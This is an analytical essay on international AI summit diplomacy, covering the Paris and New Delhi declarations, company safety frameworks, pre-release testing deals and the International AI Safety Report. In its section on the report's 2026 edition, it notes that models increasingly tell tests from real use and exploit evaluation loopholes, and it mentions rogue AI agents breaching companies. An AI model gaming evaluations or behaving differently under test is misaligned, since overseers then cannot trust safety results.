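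In the United States, the declarations had less resistance to national AI competition to remove. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, opponents backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In the campaign that Transformer describes, they relied on the threat from China, although the United States had signed two summit declarations by then and they could have argued that international cooperation made a state law unnecessary.

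American opinion may now provide a better test. Edelman said in June 2026 that AI was polling badly and that communities were resisting new data centres. If officials use the declarations as political cover for competing, they should now be citing them more. In the weeks before Edelman spoke, however, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had been telling Americans that they "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

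### Signs that would count for or against it

If the reflection view is right, governments will keep changing their AI policies in response to elections, new models and their rivals' moves, and those policies will not regularly shift in the months after a summit. Countries in similar positions will behave alike whether or not they signed. The Geneva text will mention severe risks again only if the US and Chinese governments have already begun to treat those risks as their own problems, and its wording will go no further than those governments already have.

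The view that the declarations did not shape the competition would be weaker if opponents used a declaration to stop a competitive policy, or if officials regularly used one to win over critics. The European Union's decision in 2026 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months is a good place to look for such uses, because European politicians who loosen AI rules face more opposition than American ones. Internal papers could settle the matter more directly if they showed that officials changed a subsidy, an export control or a safety rule because of a summit agreement.

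## What happened at Paris in 2025, and what the American and British refusals show

The Paris summit is the best available test of the view that declarations give governments easy cover for competing over AI. If that view is right, the United States and Britain should have been glad to sign a declaration that obliged them to do nothing, but both refused. A year later both signed in New Delhi, although by then American officials were more hostile to international oversight of AI than they had been in Paris.

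### A summit about action

France turned Britain's AI Safety Summit into an AI Action Summit with five topics: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Council of the European Union described this scope as broader than that of the first two summits. More than 1,000 people took part, including several dozen heads of state. Around 100 side events ran over about ten days, and some dealt with loss of human control over frontier AI. According to CSIS, investors and companies looked for business while most other participants seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

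Emmanuel Macron used the first day to promote France. His government announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in French AI over the next few years. In a speech at the Grand Palais he said the country's nuclear power stations gave it an advantage in running data centres, and answered Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". The next day Ursula von der Leyen explained where the European Union's €200 billion would come from. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and a new European Commission programme, InvestAI, would add €50 billion. Three-quarters of the total was therefore private money that companies and investors hoped to spend.

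Both leaders also promised to cut red tape, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW. Macron added that without rules, people would reject AI as unreliable.

### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after taking office. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points, none of which concerned the declaration: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration's policy would favour workers.

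Vance was open about national competition. He called the United States the leader in AI, said the administration planned to keep it that way, and promised that the most powerful systems would be built there with American chips. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, arguing that it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that large companies often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from smaller rivals.

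Vance spent much of the speech complaining about Europe. He criticized the European Union's rules on privacy and online content, and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He then warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidized technology. He did not name China, but its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting yards away, according to a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Vance left before von der Leyen spoke.

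He did not reject international rules altogether, however. He said that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI instead of strangling it.

### Critics with different complaints

Researchers and campaigners who worried about severe risks thought the declaration was empty. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it, because it was vague and lacked ambition. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the leaked draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

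Others were more concerned with present harms or politics. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that governments had created no tools for holding companies to account. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, said it was misleading to claim that regulation stifles innovation. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital was more positive, and thought the communiqué mattered much less than the money and institutions that came out of the summit, such as Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI.

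Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". In its statement, Anthropic asked governments to pay more attention to weapons misuse and to models that deceive their users, but its first demand was that democracies stay ahead in AI, partly by controlling the supply of chips. Amodei thus wanted the next summit to deal more with both risk and national competition, so people who criticized the Paris text did not always object to that competition.

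### What Britain said

American objections to the draft became public before the summit closed. On 10 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The next day Downing Street confirmed that Britain would not sign. A spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions" about national security. He also said, "This isn't about the US", LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported.

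Ministers never gave more specific reasons. Patrick Vallance, a minister in the House of Lords, received a written question about whether Britain would suggest amendments. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), he repeated the two reasons, proposed no amendment, and promised that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits. In April Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another peer asked why Britain had not signed, and Twycross (2025), also a minister, gave the same two reasons in nearly the same words.

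The official reasons have some basis. The Paris text contains little about how global governance would work and nothing about national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, which suggests that its security concern was real. It also signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability, so it had no general objection to summit texts or to environmental language.

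But Britain's reasons for refusing to sign in Paris don't explain why it signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, since that text is no clearer on global governance and no stronger on national security. A person close to the government also told the Financial Times that the Paris wording was "too restrictive", according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, Unique Tokens' repost of the newspaper's report. It is hard to see how the wording could be both too vague and too restrictive, unless the complaints were about different passages.

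Britain has made the same choice as the United States at all four summits. Before Paris, the former AI Safety Institute employee Herbie Bradley told Transformer that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Afterwards, Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data wondered whether the government was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". A wish to stay close to Washington probably mattered more than the declaration's wording, but that is an inference from the two countries' matching choices, and British officials have denied it.

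### What the Americans objected to

The United States did not immediately give a reason for not signing, Pineau and colleagues reported. Press accounts gave two explanations. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* reported that American officials disliked the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. One of the declaration's priorities was stronger international cooperation on governance.

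Both explanations are plausible. Vance's attack on "ideological bias" fits the first, and Transformer had predicted that the administration might not sign because the draft stressed diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The timing also made a refusal more likely, because the wording was settled when Trump had been in office for only 15 days.

Later American statements are clearer, though hindsight may have shaped them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that international bodies promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". That September, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that American officials had not explicitly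 taken this position at the time of the Paris summit.

### Why refuse a text with no obligations?

The United States may have refused to sign because other governments could later hold it to the text. Had it signed, they could have quoted the text's support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel when Washington attacked the dialogue seven months later. Refusing for that reason would fit the channel view.

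But the evidence for this is weak. The UN General Assembly approved the dialogue and the panel by consensus in August 2025, and the United States denounced global governance of AI a month later. If going along with a UN resolution did not restrain the administration, a signature in Paris would hardly have done so. Signing was more likely to hurt Trump at home, where his supporters would have disliked a pledge on diversity and inclusion. So the refusal only slightly supports the channel view. It shows that governments care what they sign, but the disputed words were not about limits on frontier AI.

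Another answer is that competing openly had become acceptable, so the United States no longer needed cover. Vance announced his government's ambitions to a hall full of foreign leaders, and at least some Americans approved. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, praised a "powerful keynote address". This is fairly strong evidence that the Trump administration did not depend on declarations for cover. It does not show that the Biden administration had no use for them, since it had different supporters.

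A change of president explains the American refusal more simply than the cover view does. Someone who holds that view could reply that Bletchley and Seoul had already made national programmes look so respectable that governments no longer needed a declaration as cover. But then signing and refusing would both confirm the theory, and nothing that happened in Paris could count against it.

Britain is a better case for the cover view, because it had presented itself as a leader on AI safety and had more to lose by refusing. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility". The embarrassment lasted for months, and peers were still asking about the decision in July. But they asked why Britain had not signed, not whether it should be trying to get ahead in AI. Ministers answered with two stock reasons, which were enough. Refusing did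 some harm to the government, as the cover view predicts, but the harm was small and didn't visibly make British AI policy harder to pursue.

The best-supported explanation is that the dispute was over wording that had little to do with an AI race. The reported American objections concerned inclusion, sustainability and multilateral governance. If those accounts are right, the refusal is weaker evidence about all three views than it first appears. The United States may have rejected a declaration that would have given national competition useful cover because it disliked other parts of the text.

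The behaviour of the countries that did sign is more informative. France wrthe declaration and the European Union endorsed it, and both announced huge investments at the same event. The United States refused and promised to stay in the lead, while Britain refused a month after publishing a growth plan for AI. Signing made no visible difference to how openly any of them competed. That favours the reflection view quite strongly, though announcements made in one week are a poor guide to policy over several years. The declaration may still have reassured some Europeans, but France and the Commission did not act as if they wanted to distract attention from their spending.

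After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. The series continued, which slightly favours the channel view, but for a time even some governments that had signed doubted it was worth keeping.

### The American signature at New Delhi

The United States had not softened its position by February 2026, although it went on to endorse the declaration of that month's summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He dismissed international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and described the AI Action Plan as a strategy for winning the AI race. He also doubted that renaming the summits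 from safety to action to impact had been much more than "cosmetic".

The text had changed more than the American position. It no longer mentioned the UN panel and dialogue, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, pointed out that the passage on security and voluntary measures matched the administration's positions. Since the document contained no global governance, Kratsios could reject it in his speech and still sign without contradicting himself.

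This also helps explain the Paris refusal. The New Delhi text still has sections on democratizing AI resources and on access for social empowerment, and it acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. An administration that objected mainly to inclusive or environmental language would have had reason to object to this text too. Opposition to multilateral governance therefore better explains the Paris refusal, although the words "diversity" and "inclusive" may have mattered when Trump had just returned to office.

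The United States had other reasons to please India, its host. Nolan notes that relations between the two countries were recovering from a dispute over Russian oil. In the same week they signed an AI partnership in which they rejected the "paralysis of fear" and promised to align their regulatory systems, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. Kratsios also used his speech to launch programmes to help other countries buy American AI. Refusing to sign India's declaration would have hurt that sales effort, and signing it had no drawback for the United States.

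The reversal is the strongest piece of evidence for the reflection view. The United States refused a weak text that leaned towards UN governance, then signed a weaker one that suited its existing policy. It is unclear whether American negotiators obtained the voluntary language or India chose it for its own reasons, but either way the administration did not have to change its policy to sign.

New Delhi offers little support for the cover view, since the head of the American delegation talked about winning a race in front of the other signatories. Supporters of the channel view can say that the United States came back, which keeps it involved for Geneva. That has some value, but governments secured it by removing most of what a later negotiator could use.

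### China's two signatures

China signed in Paris and again in New Delhi, although the two texts treat the UN differently and the Paris declaration suited it better. China's support for global governance is partly a way of competing. CSIS argues that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a way to blunt American leadership and win influence, especially among developing countries. At the Security Council in September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for rules based on international consensus and attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls.

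The American refusal made signing the Paris declaration more valuable to China, which could look like the responsible power without giving up any part of its AI programme. *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, contrasted the 61 signatories, "including China", with the two governments that had declined.

China's signature is the best support Paris offers for the cover view, though the audience was abroad, not at home. Signing improved China's reputation without committing it to anything, and China had an obvious use for that reputation in its rivalry with the United States. The support is still only moderate. Making the case would require evidence that the signature lowered resistance to Chinese AI policy somewhere, for example by making a developing country more willing to buy Chinese systems. China also had ordinary reasons to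 sign, since the declaration repeated positions it had taken at the UN for years, and the reflection view explains that just as well.

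## What became of the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

Signing a declaration places little burden on a government if nobody keeps the promises in it. Most of the Bletchley and Seoul wording is too vague to check, but governments and companies made three promises that outsiders can compare with what happened. At Bletchley, they planned to have new models tested before release. At Seoul, ministers planned to propose thresholds for severe risk, and companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

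### Testing models before release

The British hosts described the testing agreement in stronger terms than the participants did. In its summary as chair, the UK government wrote of "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". In the session's own statement, which the UK also published, governments only recognized "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, both before and after release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the companies present, but none of them undertook in the statement to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

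In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to early testing had not yet given Britain's institute access. The institute, now the UK AI Security Institute, gave a more positive account that spring. It had tested one frontier model before release and reported "real engagement" from leading companies since the Bletchley agreement. By November it had tested 16 models, according to Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That total probably includes models already on the market, because the institute had tested publicly available models in April.

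The American government made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration kept them but renegotiated the terms to fit its priorities, MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports. In May 2026 the government's testing body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do. This is more access than anyone promised at Bletchley, but one stated purpose of the agreements is to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition".

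Britain meanwhile came to depend on American permission to test new models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Five months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, explaining that "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, which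 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted as the second such case in a month.

The request partly fits the Bletchley statement. Governments there took responsibility for models developed in their own countries, and planned to work with others that had "aligned interests" where appropriate. An American government that tests American models first is keeping to that wording. The request fits less well with their plan to share test results, where they safely could, with countries where companies would deploy the models. Either way, Washington now uses a safety arrangement to influence which allies see the strongest models, and when. No other promise from the summits has served national competition so directly, although American security agencies would probably have wanted early access to such models anyway.

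Outsiders still cannot answer the question that Axios raised in 2023. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The timing suggests that those breaches mattered more than any summit agreement. The administration did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides.

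### Thresholds for severe risk

In paragraph W3 of the Seoul statement (Australian government copy), ministers said they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds for severe risk and the capabilities that could cause it. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. That wording is almost impossible to violate, because a government can have an ambition and produce nothing.

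British officials made the commitment sound firmer when they announced, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would likewise "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

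Governments had planned the work on thresholds for the Paris summit, but they adopted none in the declaration there or in the one from the next summit, in New Delhi. Officials may have exchanged draft proposals before Paris without publishing them.

Under the commitments companies made at Seoul, each developer sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". The same dangerous ability can therefore put a model over one company's threshold but not another's.

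In November 2026, Chinese and foreign specialists were still recommending that capability thresholds be set in advance where the consequences of a failure could be widespread and hard to reverse. Their World Internet Conference report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found most of the 24 countries it reviewed relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Thresholds would be of limited use in a country that cannot tell when a model has crossed them. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries reviewed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

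### The companies' safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were the most demanding promises of the summit series. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, how it would stay below that level, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments have made no comparable promise about their own programmes in any declaration.

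By the deadline in February 2025, six of the 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Four more companies signed after Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. The total had not changed by late 2025, when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gave the position as follows.

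| Outcome by late 2025 | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework on severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

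None of the three Chinese signatories had published a frontier safety policy, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Neither had Mistral, the best-known French developer, although the policies were due by the summit France hosted. Most of the leading American developers did publish. The commitments therefore did little to reassure Americans who worry about Chinese developers, and they gave Chinese companies' foreign customers little to check.

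A company can publish a framework without making it rigorous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was not due to technical difficulty. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the central requirement of the Seoul text. Plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research that companies hoped to do.

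The scores measure what companies had put on paper, which may be better or worse than what staff do, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company kept 18 per cent of its Seoul promises. The reviewers all did the work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and one of them helped write the standard behind the criteria. They also accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding about vague language is harder to dismiss. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which could make a broken promise hard to detect.

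Several frameworks also measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, since each company can use the others' releases to justify its own. A company could then release a dangerous model because a rival had done so first, which is what people who fear an AI race most want to prevent.

Not all 12 documents can be credited to the Seoul summit. Companies, including Anthropic, began publishing such policies in September 2023, two months before Bletchley. The request to publish in the British press release therefore included the words "unless they have already done so". But some developers published theirs only in the last days before Paris, which suggests that they hurried to meet the deadline.

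Companies also revise their frameworks after publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework. The Seoul text permits revisions if a company publicly explains its reasons, and new models may well require them. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. A company that weakens a commitment this way breaks its promise on transparency, even if the new policy is sensible.

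In New Delhi in February 2026, companies made another set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These concern sharing anonymized data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Both are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers neglect, but neither would oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model. The company pledges changed in the same direction as the governments' declarations.

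### From frameworks to law

Legislators in Europe and California have since written safety frameworks into law. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues, who describe both laws, note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

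Their account documents part of a link between Seoul and the laws. Companies promised frameworks at the summit, most published one, and legislators then wrote laws around the same kind of document. This sequence does not show that the summit produced the laws. The European Union reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before Seoul, so the Act's duties had a separate origin and the frameworks affected at most how companies meet them. California's legislators could also have copied policies that companies had published before any summit.

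New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It resembles the Seoul commitments, but that alone is not evidence that its sponsors drew on them.

The voluntary frameworks may still have made these laws easier to pass. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can also more easily accept a bill that requires what they already do. This is roughly how supporters of the channel view expect voluntary commitments to become law. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the Seoul ministers' passage on risk frameworks left out.

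The weakness is that a company writes the document it can be punished for violating. Vague promises create less legal risk than precise ones, so the penalty could encourage the vague language that reviewers criticized. The European criteria should limit this more than a requirement only to publish would.

Britain, the host of Bletchley, has no such law. Officials told Hersey in November 2024 that promised legislation would write the institute's powers into law, but in May 2026 The Star reported that the institute still had no regulatory power. During the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly had asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory rules. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the company commitments a historic first.

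That reply is rare direct evidence for the cover view, because a government answered a question about regulation by pointing to a summit promise. But it is weak evidence, since the reply came from a press office promoting its own announcement that day, and the Labour government that took office two months later still promised a law. The case would be much stronger if ministers had kept giving the same answer for years.

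### The White House accord

The US federal government has continued to rely on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal) adds that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

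In December the White House set deadlines for the accord. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments and published a framework, so the accord adds no new company. External auditors would still fill a gap, because Stelling and colleagues found almost no independent oversight in the frameworks. As with the RAISE Act, the overlap in content does not show that the White House was carrying out a promise from Seoul.

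Companies' record on their promises to the White House suggests what to expect of those made at Bletchley and Seoul. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well their public conduct matched them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, each scored at least 66 per cent. The other ten averaged about 41 per cent, and none exceeded 60. Companies that signed earlier also did better, but this may be because the most willing companies signed first. In that case, the differences between companies mostly existed before the promises were made.

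The six companies could meet the end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors without letting them see unreleased models, publish unfavourable reports or delay releases. Those powers matter more than the hiring itself, which will be fairly easy to check.

### What the record implies for decoupling and hardening

Of the three promises, the ministers' plan for thresholds is the best example of decoupling, because governments took credit for it and then left it out of the next declaration. The company frameworks are a partial example, because many are formal documents that leave the important decisions open.

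The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. Companies have changed their systems as a result. These tests fit poorly with the idea that the promises were kept separate from practice, because an organization that wants that separation avoids inspections. But neither the British nor the American testers can stop a model's release. In 2024 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* set out a path on which regulators would eventually use such tests to decide whether a company could deploy a high-risk model.

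The summit promises about disclosure have moved furthest from voluntary commitment to law. European and Californian law now gives companies reasons to describe their precautions and stick to them, but each company still mostly decides for itself when to honor the Seoul promise to stop building a model that cannot be made safe. The governments that made any of the promises binding were also acting on plans of their own, and the rules they made bind companies rather than governments. A company in California can now be fined for ignoring its safety framework, but the American and Chinese governments are still as free to build whatever they like as they were before Bletchley.

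## Whether the safety report and the institute network survived Paris

Governments also started two joint projects at the first two summits. At Bletchley they agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science on advanced AI. The annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration led to a network of the government institutes that test AI models. The channel view depends heavily on both, because its supporters expect later negotiators to draw on shared evidence and working contacts.

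### What counts as survival

Existence is the easiest of four tests of whether the report and the network survived, because an organization can keep meeting after it stops doing the work people wanted from it. The report and the network still exist if they have published something or met in the past year. They still study severe risks if they cover the dangers ministers described at Seoul, such as weapons and loss of human control. They still include the main AI powers only if the American and Chinese governments both take part, because a Stanford professor or a Chinese company cannot commit either government to anything.

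The hardest test is whether the safety report and the institute network affect decisions. Evidence of that would be a law, a safety rule or a model release that somebody changed because of their findings, not just praise from a minister.

### Three editions of the report

Britain commissioned the report after Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio's team finished an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out shortly before the Paris summit. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

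| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries with a nominee on the advisory panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| American nominee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese nominee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | General-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | Much the same, with more on openly released models | "Emerging risks" at the frontier; the four wider topics dropped |

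Governments have less influence over the report than its name suggests. Each participating government nominates one person to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to print. They recommend no policies, and each edition carries a disclaimer that they do not speak for any government. This independence helps explain why they could keep describing severe risks after governments dropped the subject from their declarations.

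The report's scope narrowed while that of the declarations broadened. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these, partly because a new UN panel would cover broader concerns, and kept those on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. To explain the narrower focus, Bengio and colleagues quoted the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Supporters of the channel view expect people to reuse the Bletchley wording in this way, although here it determined only what scientists would write about.

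The 2026 edition also reported that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a problem for the Bletchley plan to test models before release, because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. Work on the text of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note warning that AI had become more capable since the text was written. The team then published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. In October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities, and in November a second update by Bengio and colleagues, under the same title, covered safeguards and risk management.

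The report also depends heavily on one government. Its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Mila, a research institute in Montreal, supplies the rest of the staff. The 2025 edition lists eight of the ten secretariat members at AISI, and the 2026 edition lists nine of 14 there. The opening pages of the three editions give no budget. British support has lasted through one change of government, since a Conservative minister wrote a foreword to the interim report and Labour ministers contributed to the next two editions.

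### The missing American nominee

When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, although American officials had given feedback on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

The published lists support this. In January 2025 the American nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The 2026 list names every country from the 2025 panel except the United States. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", but that total includes the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Bengio's website gives the number of nominating countries as 29 in its entry for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The November 2025 update still counted 30, so the United States probably left during the following winter, about a year into Donald Trump's second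 term.

The report lost little in practice. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. But in Peter Haas's theory, experts gain influence only if their interpretation becomes routine inside ministries, and the United States no longer has an official whose job includes commenting on the drafts. A foreign negotiator would also find it harder to hold Washington to the findings of a report it chose not to support.

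China's nominee stayed on the panel, but the 2026 list of reviewers includes no Chinese company. The Chinese developer Zhipu had reviewed the 2025 edition.

### The institute network and its joint tests

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit. In the following months, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* urged the network's members to agree on objectives, deliverables and a timetable. The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election.

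The network's members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence", given that it had attended Bletchley. China had not endorsed the Seoul texts that led to the network, so this was a group of American allies and friendly states from the start.

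The network's original purpose was safety. In their *Mission statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), members said they would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimize harm. Raimondo told the San Francisco meeting that advancing AI as quickly as possible "isn't the smart thing to do" if nobody thinks about the consequences, TIME reported. The governments also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting, but that money was not for running the network. Later announcements give no staff numbers or operating budget for it.

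The members' main joint work has been a series of test exercises, beginning in San Francisco. In the second, presented in Paris in February 2025, they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. They also compared automated graders with human ones, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In the third, published in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, they tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. One group of institutes looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at cybersecurity.

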